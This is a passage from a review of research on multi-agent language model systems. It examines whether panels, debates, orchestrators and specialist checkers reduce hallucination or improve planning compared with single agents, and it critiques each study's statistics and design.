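PACE measures accuracy, as do most tests of specialist panels in medicine. Jang and colleagues cite three such systems as evidence that collaboration improves clinical performance: MDAgents (2024) for diagnosis, CARE-AD (2025) for predicting Alzheimer's disease from clinical notes, and a 2025 system that assigns diagnosis codes. They object to treating these gains as evidence of trustworthiness because most evaluations score only task performance. A panel can score higher without inventing fewer facts. If it used more computation than the single agent, that could explain the gain instead of the discussion.

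Jang and colleagues therefore measured task performance and hallucination in the same outputs. They compared a single agent with a panel, a debate and a layered system of proposers, refiners and an aggregator. The panel consisted of a diagnostician, a pharmacist and a general fact-checker, all created by role prompts, and a moderator. They tested four models (GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.2-3B) on 200 items from each of three tasks:

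- **Exam questions:** the system answers a multiple-choice question about a case from memory.
- **Patient notes:** it answers a question about a patient, with the discharge notes supplied.
- **Error detection:** it compares a discharge summary with the record of the hospital stay, marks every unsupported statement and gives a reason.

Groups scored higher than the single agent in 23 of 36 comparisons, where about half would be expected if collaboration made no difference. A group had the best score on every task, but two of the three margins were small. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's score rose from 87.5% to 89.5% on exam questions (four more right answers out of 200) and from 93.5% to 95.0% on patient notes (three more out of 200). GPT-5.4-mini gained more on error detection, rising from 0.415 to 0.497 on a scale where 1 is perfect. More sampling could explain some of the gains, because the single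 agent called the model once, while the panel called it four times and the layered system seven times.

### Counting hallucinations claim by claim

To measure hallucination, another model, Gemma 4 31B, split each written rationale into individual claims and judged them. For exam questions, it compared each claim with the case, the answer options and a human-written explanation. If these neither supported nor refuted the claim, it searched 346,691 passages from medical textbooks and reference articles. A claim counted as a contradiction if any of these sources refuted it, and as a fabrication if none could support or refute it. For the other two tasks, the model looked for claims that conflicted with the patient's documents or with each other. The hallucination rate is the share of a rationale's claims with any of these errors, averaged over all rationales.

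Collaboration measurably changed this rate in 12 of the 36 comparisons. In the other 24, the change was too small to distinguish from zero with 200 items. The four measurable decreases were all for GPT-5.4-mini, and the eight measurable increases were spread over the other three models. Chance alone would produce about two measurable changes in 36 comparisons, and they would be unlikely to divide by model in this way.

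Models that scored higher on the tasks also tended to hallucinate less, with correlations between −0.82 and −0.97. But among the four arrangements of a single model, the correlation between task score and hallucination ranged from −0.82 to +0.94, so an arrangement with a higher task score could hallucinate less or more.

Jang and colleagues then increased each group from three agents to seven. For the two models in this test, each pair of figures in the table gives the hallucination rate, in per cent, with three agents and then with seven.

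| Model and task | Single agent | Panel | Debate | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, exam questions | 15.3 | 13.1 / 13.6 | 14.3 / 14.8 | 13.6 / 15.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, exam questions | 29.7 | 32.6 / 33.6 | 35.1 / 33.7 | 32.5 / 33.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, patient notes | 2.8 | 2.2 / 1.7 | 2.8 / 2.7 | 2.4 / 2.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, patient notes | 14.2 | 13.9 / 14.5 | 15.2 / 14.7 | 14.6 / 14.1 |

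Only one of the 12 changes from three to seven agents was measurable. Five of the six rates rose slightly on exam questions, which depend on medical knowledge, while four of the six fell slightly on patient notes, which contain the answer. This is what we would expect if extra agents can catch a misread document but can't supply a missing fact, though the changes are too small to prove it.

Contradictions and fabrications didn't always rise or fall together. On exam questions, the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's claims that contradicted the reference textbooks fell from 5.6% to 4.9% with a panel, but the share that were fabrications rose from 14.7% to 17.4%. A claim counts as a fabrication if the textbooks don't cover it, even if it's correct, so the fabrication rates are upper bounds.

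### Replacing only the aggregator

In all the tests so far, every agent in a group ran on the same model. Jang and colleagues also tested the layered system by keeping one model's proposals and refinements and having another model write the final answer. The table shows the percentage of claims in the exam answers that were contradictions. The last row is for each model working alone.

| Proposals from | GPT-5.4-mini aggregates | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash aggregates | Qwen3-32B aggregates | Llama-3.2-3B aggregates |
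|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.3 | 7.8 | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.4 | 6.0 | 11.1 | 14.8 |
| No group | 4.2 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 14.0 |

When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the final answer from Llama's proposals, the contradiction rate fell from 14.8% to 4.4%. But GPT-5.4-mini's rate on its own was 4.2%, so Llama's six proposals had no measurable benefit. GPT-5.4-mini saw the original question and may have answered it without relying on the proposals.

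The contradiction rate was also low, at 3.1%, when the roles were reversed and Llama wrote the final answer from GPT-5.4-mini's proposals. A weak model can apparently pass on good material that it couldn't have produced. Rates were high only when weaker models wrote both the proposals and the final answer.

The same swap had little effect for Qwen3-32B on error detection, where the share of claims that conflicted with the documents rose from 9.6% to 10.2%. GPT-5.4-mini had no advantage over Qwen on that task that the swap could transfer.

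### Showing a model its own errors

In every group in the study, a model revises text it has read. To test how well each model revises, Jang and colleagues showed it the claims the judge had flagged in its own single-agent answers and asked it to answer again. When a flagged claim was a contradiction on an exam question, the model also saw the passage that refuted it.

GPT-5.4-mini's contradictions fell from 4.2% to 2.0% of claims, and its fabrications fell by a third. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash improved less, and for Qwen3-32B only contradictions fell. Llama's contradictions fell from 14.0% to 12.6%, which could be chance, and its fabrications didn't fall.

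This experiment supplies the missing fact and points out the error, so in the earlier model of checking, $k$ and $d$ are both 1 for contradictions. It therefore roughly measures $a$, the chance that the planner adopts a correction and gets it right. On that reading, $a$ was about 0.5 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.1 for Llama. These are net figures, because a rewrite can also introduce new errors. With $a$ this low, a well-informed checker would do little good if Llama still wrote the final answer. In the swap, letting the checker write it worked far better.

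The table shows the average change in the share of claims that are hallucinated, in percentage points, for these corrections and for collaboration. Negative numbers mean fewer hallucinations.

| Model | After seeing its errors | With collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −2.5 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.7 | +1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.3 | +1.7 |

The four models rank in the same order in both columns, but this would happen by chance once in 24 times, so it is suggestive at best. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash used the corrections well but gained nothing on average from a group, so the ability to revise isn't enough. In a group nobody marks the errors, and models are worse at finding errors than at fixing them.

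The corrections may also look more effective than they were. Only answers with flagged errors were eligible for a second attempt, and some of those would have improved on any second attempt. Jang and colleagues describe no control in which a model answered again without seeing the flags.

### What the clinical study can support

Jang and colleagues conclude that collaboration redistributes the abilities its models already have rather than adding new ones. Results differed much more between models than between arrangements of agents, and adding agents made little difference. A mixed group did about as well as its better member. One would expect this if all the agents in a group lack the same facts.

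However, the conclusion covers only the groups in the study. All the agents were copies of one model, except in the aggregator swap, and none could search for documents or use tools. The study didn't test, for example, a pharmacist agent with a current drug database, which might well supply a fact that the others lack. It also switched off the models' reasoning modes, which can help them recall stored facts, and included none of the strongest models of 2026.

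The AI judge adds some uncertainty. Two of the researchers labelled 150 exam claims by hand and agreed with each other on only 64%. The judge agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other, but that is a low standard. It was least reliable on claims that contradicted one another, so the rise in such contradictions for Llama on patient notes, from 1.5% to 2.9% of claims, is uncertain. The study ran each combination of model and system only once, and it didn't count important findings that a rationale left out.

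Unequal budgets matter less here than for the accuracy scores, because the groups had several times as many calls as the single agent and still produced at least as many hallucinations on average for three of the four models.

### Review chains without a factual check

Some systems pass an answer along a chain of reviewers. Gosmar and Dahl (2026) tested such a chain in *Hallucination Mitigation Using Agentic AI Natural Language-Based Frameworks*, a revised version of a study from January 2025. The agents exchanged messages in a standard format called the Open Floor Protocol. A language model generated 310 prompts about invented subjects, such as a lost library with writings by extraterrestrials. A GPT-3.5 agent answered each prompt, with instructions not to say that anything was fictional. Two GPT-4o agents then revised the answer in turn, with instructions to add disclaimers, and a third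 GPT-4o agent scored all three versions.

The hallucination score for each version was

$$\frac{\text{claims} + \text{evidence} - \text{disclaimers} - \text{framing}}{12}$$

where "claims" is the density of statements presented as fact, "evidence" counts appeals to real-world sources, and the other two terms count labels and phrases that mark the text as fiction. A lower score is better. The average fell from 0.001 to −0.131, and the score improved on 302 of the 310 prompts.

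The improvement came from disclaimers and framing, which rose by 0.75 and 0.83, while factual claims fell by only 0.015 and appeals to evidence rose by 0.020. In the final text about the library, scholars still "are said to have made significant discoveries" from its books. Gosmar and Dahl say that the score measures how a text presents its content, not whether the content is true. They also withdrew the original version's percentages, which had put the improvement at over 2,700%, because the starting score was almost zero.

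The test shows that reviewers can reliably label speculation when told to. It doesn't show that this requires several agents, since a single GPT-4o agent with the same instruction might have done as well. It also can't show that reviewers correct false statements, because no step compared the text with an independent source.

Gosmar and Dahl also summarize an earlier test in which agents reviewed articles about a fictional Danish artist. Strong models of the time recognized almost every time that the artist was made up, and 85% to 100% of the articles were successfully revised after their feedback. Ferrando and colleagues' work on entity recognition suggests that an unfamiliar name may be enough to alert a model. The insulation plan contains no unfamiliar names. A reviewer without the rule about old brick could add a note that the plan's assumptions are unverified, which would improve the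 score, but the plan would still specify foil-faced boards.

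## Tests on plans and multi-step tasks

Unlike an agent that only writes an answer, an agent that carries out a plan can use the result of each step to correct the next. Working in a group may also hinder it more, because sending messages takes effort away from the task. Results for exam questions and written reasons therefore don't show whether groups plan better than single agents.

### A comparison across six kinds of task

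*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (first released in December 2025), by Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT, compares a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements: independent agents, agents that debate, an orchestrator with workers, and a hybrid in which the workers also message one another. The revised version tests nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Most groups had three agents, plus an orchestrator where the arrangement required one. The paper covers 260 configurations instead of the full 270 because one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks.

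The table shows the average percentage of tasks that each arrangement completed on five of the benchmarks. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published percentage changes.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Independent | Debate | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior analyst | 34.9 | about 55 | 60.9 | 63.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 31.8 | about 21 | 34.7 | about 32 |
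| Workbench | Office work, such as email and calendars | 62.9 | about 56 | 66.4 | 62.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 52.2 | 44.4 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 33.2 | 28.2 |

On Finance Agent, the orchestrator raised the success rate by 28 percentage points, a relative gain of 80.8%. On PlanCraft, every kind of group did worse than the single agent. The relative losses ranged from 39% for the hybrid to 70% for independent agents. The average relative change across all groups and benchmarks was −0.3%.

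On the sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, agents type commands to administer computers or train models. Independent agents did about as well as a single agent (35.0% against 34.4%), and the orchestrator did worse (27.8%). Each configuration attempted only 20 tasks on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, so an individual score could be off by about 20 points, though the averages over eight models are more reliable.

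Kim and colleagues describe the computing budgets as matched, but they report that a single agent took 7.2 turns on average, compared with 27.7 for an orchestrated group and 44.3 for a hybrid. An orchestrated group also used about three times as many tokens per success as a single agent. Some of the gain on Finance Agent may therefore come from extra work. Each agent in a group also had fewer steps than the single agent, which may have hurt groups on tasks that one agent has to follow from start to finish.

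### Why groups helped with finance but not with crafting

Kim and colleagues explain the contrast with records of individual runs. In one PlanCraft task, a single agent makes a wall from diorite, a kind of stone, in three turns. It looks up the recipe, moves the diorite to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. An orchestrated group assigns the recipe lookup to one worker, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third worker does anything necessary, because looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent can already see the inventory. The group also uses part of its budget on messages between the workers.

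In a Finance Agent task about a merger, a single agent searches the news, looks briefly at company filings, and then follows other leads one at a time, without covering enough of the relevant information. In the orchestrated group, one worker reads news and regulatory information, another studies the filings, and a third assesses the effect on the business. The orchestrator then combines their findings. This works because each worker can start without waiting for another's result.

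The groups that did well on Finance Agent probably benefited from dividing the search. In the main comparison, all agents within a group used the same model and had the same tools, so the single agent could also have found any filing that a worker found if it had searched longer. Kim and colleagues also chose tasks that depend more on interaction than on memorized facts, so a gain on them doesn't show that one agent supplied a rule that another had never learned.

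Finding more documents may still reduce hallucination, because an agent that has read a company's accounts is less likely to invent the company's revenue. The success rates don't separate this effect from better calculation or more complete answers.

PlanCraft doesn't test knowledge gaps well either, because its agents can look up recipes. It tests what happens when a group divides a task whose rules are available to every agent, so it doesn't show whether a specialist could have helped an agent that lacked those rules.

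In a smaller experiment on BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in 13 groups, so the agents might have known different things. With an orchestrator, the mixed groups scored 12.6 points lower on average than groups of only the stronger model. In debates, they scored 2.0 points higher, which Kim and colleagues attribute mostly to the stronger model.

Nearly all of these groups paired a larger and a smaller model from the same company, and the smaller one may have had little knowledge that the larger one lacked. The published list includes one pairing across companies, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro directed GPT-5 workers. That pairing scored 17%, 20 points below the comparison group.

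### What the error figures measure

The study's best-known figures are its "error amplification" factors: 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for debate, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues estimate these factors from the tokens in each run's records, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The factor of 17.2 therefore does not mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes. That factor is hard to interpret, because independent agents don't communicate and had no recorded coordination failures.

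A simpler measure compares how often groups and single agents fail to complete a task. If $P_{\text{group}}$ and $P_{\text{one}}$ are their success rates, the ratio is

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{1-P_{\text{group}}}{1-P_{\text{one}}}$$

Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, but the overall success rates they publish give slightly lower values. Independent agents succeeded 37.0% of the time and single agents 46.6%, so the ratio of their failure rates is $0.630/0.534 \approx 1.18$. The ratio is about 1.01 for agents with an orchestrator and 0.98 for agents that debate. Averaged over these tasks, independent agents failed somewhat more often than a single agent, and the other groups failed about as often as a single agent.

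Kim and colleagues also sorted the errors into four categories:

- **Logical contradiction:** an agent asserts two incompatible things, or draws a conclusion that conflicts with its premises.
- **Numerical drift:** rounding or conversion mistakes build up until a result is more than 5% off.
- **Context omission:** an agent leaves out something already established that the current step needs.
- **Coordination failure:** agents misread messages, clash over who does what, or work from different versions of the situation.

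The table shows how often each occurred, in per cent.

| Error | Single agent | Independent | Debate | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | 12.3–18.7 | 16.8 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| Numerical drift | 20.9–24.1 | 23.2 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Context omission | 15.8–25.2 | 24.1 | 11.2 | 8.3 |
| Coordination failure | none | 0 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

Independent agents made about as many errors of each kind as a single agent. Debate and orchestration reduced all three kinds of error that a single agent can make, and the orchestrator reduced omissions most. The hybrid's rate of numerical drift was 26.4%, higher than a single agent's, and it had coordination failures in 12.4% of cases.

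A second agent can find all three kinds in the material it reads. None of the four categories covers an error that an agent makes because it never knew a rule, such as the choice of foil-faced boards in the insulation plan.

### The ceiling near 45%

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends not to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold comes from an equation with 20 coefficients that they fitted to the 260 results. The main terms for the effect of group size are

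$$(0.040 - 0.236\,P)\,N$$

where $P$ is the single agent's success rate and $N$ is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents. Both are in standard deviations from their averages. The expression changes sign at $P = 0.040/0.236 \approx 0.17$, or 0.17 standard deviations above the average success rate, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45%.

The 45% threshold is imprecise because the 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the sign could change well above or below 45%. The second coefficient, which makes the benefit shrink as $P$ rises, is statistically significant in the basic analysis ($p = 0.004$), but not after accounting for similarity among results from the same benchmark ($p = 0.105$).

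Kim and colleagues say that the ceiling holds up under this stricter test, but the coefficient that holds up is a different one. It shows that groups do better on tasks where single agents do well, which is not evidence of a ceiling.

The threshold has some support as a rule of thumb. Its predictions were correct for 15 of 16 pairings of a model with either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. But debate improved results on Workbench, where single agents already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and an orchestrator worsened results on Terminal-Bench, where single agents were below the threshold.

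The full equation explains 37.3% of the variation in results not used to fit it ($R^2 = 0.373$). A version with only four coefficients, based on the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents, explains 36.0%. The coordination measures therefore add little to the equation's predictions of success rates.

The equation is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores, and it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. It did worse on models released later, wrongly predicting that the hybrid would do best on BrowseComp-Plus for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. A developer with a new model or a new kind of task would still have to test the arrangements directly.

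### A shared notebook for travel plans

Unlike the comparison by Kim and colleagues, *Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning* (Ou, Vaduguru and Fried, 2025) counts invented details in plans, in this case for trips of three to seven days. It uses TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents search a database of about four million entries for flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions. A plan passes only if it meets all the user's requirements and several common-sense ones, such as using places that exist in the database.

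The system has specialist agents for transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions, all running on the same model with different prompts and tools. Each specialist searches the database privately and sends its recommendations to the others. A separate agent, the compiler, writes the final plan. In the basic version, the compiler receives only the conversation, while in the version with a notebook it also receives all the specialists' search results.

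Before Ou and colleagues added the notebook, 17.5% of plans contained at least one invented name or number. The notebook reduced errors from hallucinated details by 18% and removed more than half of the errors in flight numbers. With GPT-4o, the plans met 39.8% of individual user requirements, up from 12.9%. The share of plans that passed every test rose from 1.25% to 5%. The published percentages fit a set of 80 tasks, which would mean an increase from one successful plan to four.

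The compiler invented details that a specialist could have looked up, such as the correct flight number. It had to work from a conversation that might mention the number only once, many messages earlier, or not at all. Dividing the work among specialists partly caused this failure to pass on information. A notebook wouldn't help with the insulation plan unless an agent had looked up the rule about old brick.

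Ou and colleagues then replaced the fixed order of speakers with an orchestrator that decided which agent should speak next and reflected on its choices. A flexible order matters when one decision affects another. For example, if the only suitable restaurant is expensive, the agents may need to go back and find a cheaper flight. The table shows the percentage of plans that passed every test.

| Arrangement | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
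|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.25 | 7.5 |
| Specialists without a notebook | 1.25 | not tested |
| Specialists with a notebook, fixed order | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| Specialists with a notebook and an orchestrator | 6.25 | 25.0 |

The orchestrator sent the conversation back mostly to the transport and hotel specialists. The failure rate fell from 24.5% to 11.0% for hotel requirements and from 18.2% to 13.2% for transport, but rose from 3.9% to 6.3% for restaurants. The group also ran out of steps more often. With GPT-4o, it delivered a plan for 83.75% of tasks, compared with 96.25% for the fixed order.

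With GPT-4o, dividing the work among specialists without a notebook didn't improve the pass rate over a single agent's. The notebook made the larger difference for that model. For Claude Sonnet 4, the orchestrator added ten points, although some of that gain may come from the self-reflection that Ou and colleagues introduced at the same time.

The single-agent baseline was the original TravelPlanner agent, which had neither a notebook nor an orchestrator, and Ou and colleagues do not report giving both systems the same budget. A single agent that kept its search results in a notebook might have closed much of the gap. Without that comparison, the results support giving the agent that writes the plan full access to the evidence, but they do not show that using several agents helps in itself.

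### Specialists that check optimization models

*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested specialists as checkers instead of planners. The system looks for errors in optimization models, which companies use to plan deliveries, staff rotas or power generation. A language model reads a description of the problem and writes a mathematical formulation that specifies the decisions to make, the limits on them, and the quantity to maximize or minimize. It then writes code to solve the problem.

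A formulation can be wrong even if the code returns the right answer. Suppose a company must open exactly two warehouses, but the formulation allows at most two. If the best solution under the weaker rule uses two, the answer will be correct, but the formulation may fail when costs change. For some language models, up to 31.1% of the formulations that produced the right value contained an error of this kind.

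OptArgus has one specialist for each of the three parts of the formulation and a fourth that checks the code. A conductor selects which specialists examine a case and can assign one to review another's finding. Fixed rules then merge duplicate findings, drop warnings that a more specific finding explains, and rank the rest. If no findings remain, the system reports no error.

The baseline was a single call to the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with the same materials and list of error types. Li and colleagues compared the two on 484 formulations that experts had confirmed as correct, 1,266 with one deliberately inserted error, and 6,292 written by 13 language models and labelled by experts.

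| Measure | Single agent | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct formulations with a false alarm | 51.7% | 14.7% |
| Inserted errors placed in the right broad category | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| Inserted errors given the right exact type | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| Detection score on models' own errors (0 to 1) | 0.521 | 0.617 |

The rows on inserted errors count only the first diagnosis each system returned. The detection score, F1, falls when a system misses errors or raises false alarms. OptArgus improved F1 in all four areas it checks, with the largest gain for errors in the decision variables (from 0.328 to 0.495).

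The drop in false alarms was much larger than the improvement in identifying errors. This matters because, under the earlier break-even formula with its other illustrative values unchanged, a checker with the single agent's false-alarm rate of 51.7% would do more harm than good even if it had every missing fact. At OptArgus's rate of 14.7%, the checker would break even if it had the missing fact slightly more than half the time. This calculation uses only the false-alarm rates from OptArgus, which finds errors but doesn't repair them.

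The comparison doesn't show that specialization alone caused the improvement, because OptArgus could make several calls and then filter its findings, while the baseline had one call. When Li and colleagues removed the final ranking or changed other parts of the system, results got worse, so these parts contributed too. Running every specialist on every case improved some measures slightly, but letting the conductor choose specialists took 53.6% fewer specialist calls and 33.7% fewer tokens. OptArgus also did better in a second comparison, where both systems used Qwen3-Max-Preview, though its lead in naming the exact type of an inserted error was small.

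The specialists also had no more knowledge than the baseline, because they used the same model and the same list of errors. They mostly compared the problem description, the formulation and the code. OptArgus is therefore good evidence that narrower checking tasks combined with a filter can reduce false alarms. It doesn't test what happens when the description omits a rule that an expert would know.

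### Direct tests of specialist plan review

A direct test of specialist knowledge would have the same model review the same plans with the same instructions and budget, changing only the facts available to it. Researchers would count the errors in each plan before and after the review, including any the review introduced. None of the following studies of laboratory work, engineering and software meets all these conditions.

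*PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) closely matches the planning task of interest here, but not the difference in knowledge. Agents had to plan a PCR experiment (a standard way of copying DNA) for a laboratory robot. In one arrangement, a single agent did everything. In the other, one agent searched the web for procedures, a second wrote the plan, a third criticized it and a fourth corrected it. One prompt gave detailed instructions, including volumes and the position of each sample, and the other gave mainly the goal and the equipment.

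Hsu and colleagues compared each plan with a reference and calculated an F1 score, which falls for both missing and unnecessary steps.

| Model | Group, detailed prompt | Single, detailed prompt | Group, open prompt | Single, open prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
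| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

With detailed instructions, the single agent matched or beat the group for every model. With the open prompt, which left more to work out, the group did better for three models and much worse for the two Gemini models, so the averages were almost equal (0.63 for groups and 0.65 for single agents). Hsu and colleagues conclude that groups produce more accurate and reliable plans, but these scores support that only for three models, and only with the open prompt.

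The reference plan also favours the groups, because the GPT-5 group wrote it from the detailed prompt and a biologist then checked it. That group was therefore bound to score 1.00.

The results on individual criteria give a little evidence about the agents' knowledge. With the open prompt, three of the five groups put the right reagents in the test and control samples, while none of the single agents did. Choosing reagents depends on knowing the biology, so this is the strongest sign in the study that a group's research or criticism helped. But only one group calculated the volumes correctly, compared with two single agents. The agents' roles also differed by stage of work, not by field, so any benefit could have come from the web search, the criticism or the extra attempts.

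*BioMARS* (2025) describes a system for automated biology with a more specialized reviewer, a "Knowledge Checker" that removes content inconsistent with the field. In a plan for freezing human blood-vessel cells, the checker corrected errors in the use of a centrifuge and made sure that the cells would go into liquid nitrogen. A damp specialist would need to make the same kind of correction to the insulation plan, but one case can't show how often such a checker succeeds or how many sound plans it makes worse.

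*LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (Kanamarlapudi and Praveen K, 2026) compared several kinds of reviewer on eight software design tasks, such as a billing system and a shared text editor. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the designs, and three language models rated them from 1 to 5. The scores below are weighted averages of those ratings.

| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| One attempt without review | 4.514 |
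| General reviewer, same model | 4.493 |
| Specialists in security, scalability and reliability | 4.552 |
| General reviewer, different model | 4.606 |
| Strict reviewer that demands rewrites | 4.637 |

A general reviewer from another model family did slightly better than three specialists created by role prompts. This fits the idea that a different model adds knowledge that a role prompt can't. But the strict reviewer scored highest, which suggests that instructions to rewrite weak sections can raise ratings as much as changing the model does.

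All these differences are small, and the judges rated general quality instead of counting design errors. GPT-OSS 120B, the different model that reviewed the designs, was also one of the three judges. However, the two Claude judges also rated its arrangement above the same-model review. Kanamarlapudi and Praveen K report 520 runs, but five repetitions of eight tasks in 12 arrangements would make 480.

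In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave structural engineering agents feedback from physics software and a building-code checker. Compliance with building codes rose from 56.8% to 98.6% with this feedback, but neither tool is a specialist language model.

*FactReview*, a system that reviews research papers, offers a closer test of removing a knowledge source. It checks a paper's claims against other publications, examines the experimental design, and inspects and runs the code where possible. *FactReview* (2026) reports that removing the check against the literature reduced the share of known problems it found by 14.6 percentage points, more than removing any other check. This suggests that outside knowledge helps a reviewer find errors it would otherwise miss, though part of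 the loss may come from having one fewer step in the review. The result may also not apply to plans, because a plan may give no hint of which rule to look for, while a reviewer can often look up the evidence for a claim in a finished paper.

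## How discussion between agents loses knowledge or spreads errors

A group can settle on the wrong plan even when one of its agents knows the missing rule. In the earlier formula for checking, $k$ and $d$ would then be high, but $a$, the chance that the group adopts a correction, would be low.

### Teams with one expert

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams follow a member that knows more than the rest. Four agents each answered individually, talked as a team for four rounds without assigned roles, and then answered again. The majority answer from this second round of answers became the team's answer.

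Three of the tasks come from research on human groups. In NASA Moon Survival and Lost at Sea, the team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the moon or a fire on a yacht. The error is the total number of places by which the items are out of position. In Student Body President, the team ranks four candidates, and the facts that all the agents have in common point to the wrong winner. Pappu and colleagues made one agent an expert by giving it the official reasoning about the items or all the hidden facts about the candidates.

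Some teams knew who the expert was and others didn't, which makes it possible to split a team's shortfall into two parts:

$$E_{\text{unnamed}} - E_{\text{expert}} = (E_{\text{unnamed}} - E_{\text{named}}) + (E_{\text{named}} - E_{\text{expert}})$$

Here $E$ is the ranking error. The first bracket is the error added by failing to identify the expert, and the second is the error added by failing to use an expert the team has already identified. The table shows the average errors, and its last column is for the case where all four agents had the expert's information.

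| Task | Team, expert unnamed | Team, expert named | Expert alone | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 25.1 | 25.4 | 15.0 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 31.8 | 30.6 | 21.4 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Naming the expert made almost no difference on the two survival tasks, even though the prompt told the other agents to start from the expert's complete ranking and change it only for a clear reason. On Student Body President, naming the expert removed a little under half of the shortfall. Ranking the four candidates at random gives an average error of 5, so teams that didn't know who the expert was did worse than chance, and teams that knew did only slightly better than chance.

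Four experts together did about as well as one expert alone, so four rounds of discussion alone don't make answers worse. Mixing one informed agent with three uninformed ones did make them worse. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that human teams usually match their expert once they know who the expert is.

The ranking tests used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models from 2024, and stronger models may defer to the expert more readily. The prompt's wording also matters. A prompt found by automatic search cut the error on the moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. That prompt described copying the expert's ranking exactly as the safest strategy, which leaves little reason to hold a discussion.

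### Compromise, team size and saboteurs

In one conversation on the moon task, the expert refuses to move a portable heater up the list, because the crew is on the sunlit side and spacesuits control temperature. Another agent agrees that these points are valid but still proposes eighth place as a compromise.

Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro classify the turns in 30 conversations per task. On the moon task, teams whose members proposed more compromises fell further short of the expert (a correlation of 0.55), while teams whose members deferred more came closer to matching it (−0.44). The correlations were stronger on Student Body President, at 0.69 and −0.68, but not statistically significant on Lost at Sea. Teams also did worse when the experts made concessions. These figures don't prove that compromise caused the losses, since agents may compromise more when an expert explains its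 ranking badly.

A simplified model shows why larger teams might do worse. Suppose $n$ agents settle on the average of their positions for an item, with the expert at $x_e$ and all the others at $x_o$. The team's position is then

$$x_{\text{team}} = x_o + \frac{x_e - x_o}{n}$$

If an expert ranks an item 13th, the others rank it 5th and the team averages the rankings, a team of two places it 9th, a team of four 7th and a team of eight 6th. Real teams don't average so exactly, but their shortfall also grew as teams went from two to four to eight agents. This happened on all three tasks, whether or not the team knew who the expert was.

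A compromise can be worse than either original proposal. If one agent objects to vapour-tight boards on the old brick house and three others favour them, the group might agree to use the boards but tape only some of the joints. Most of the wall still couldn't dry towards the room, and the owner would lose the benefit of a complete seal.

The same averaging limits the harm from a hostile agent. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to worsen the team's result, and the team's error on the two survival tasks hardly changed. They ran each condition only three times. None of these teams contained an expert, so the test doesn't show whether a team could follow an expert and resist a saboteur at the same time. Telling agents to copy a named expert would remove this protection if the named agent were the saboteur.

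### What the benchmark shortfall measures

Pappu and colleagues also built teams of four different models, such as GPT-5 with o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and gave them 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. They did not plant any knowledge in this experiment. The "expert" on each question was a model that had answered it correctly, so the expert changed from question to question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column counts a question as correct if any of the four models got it right alone.

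| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team, expert unnamed | Team, expert named | Best single model | Any model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 83 | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73 | 76 | 83 | 78 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 44 | 51 | 60 | 52 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14 | 28 | 36 | 29 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 61 | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

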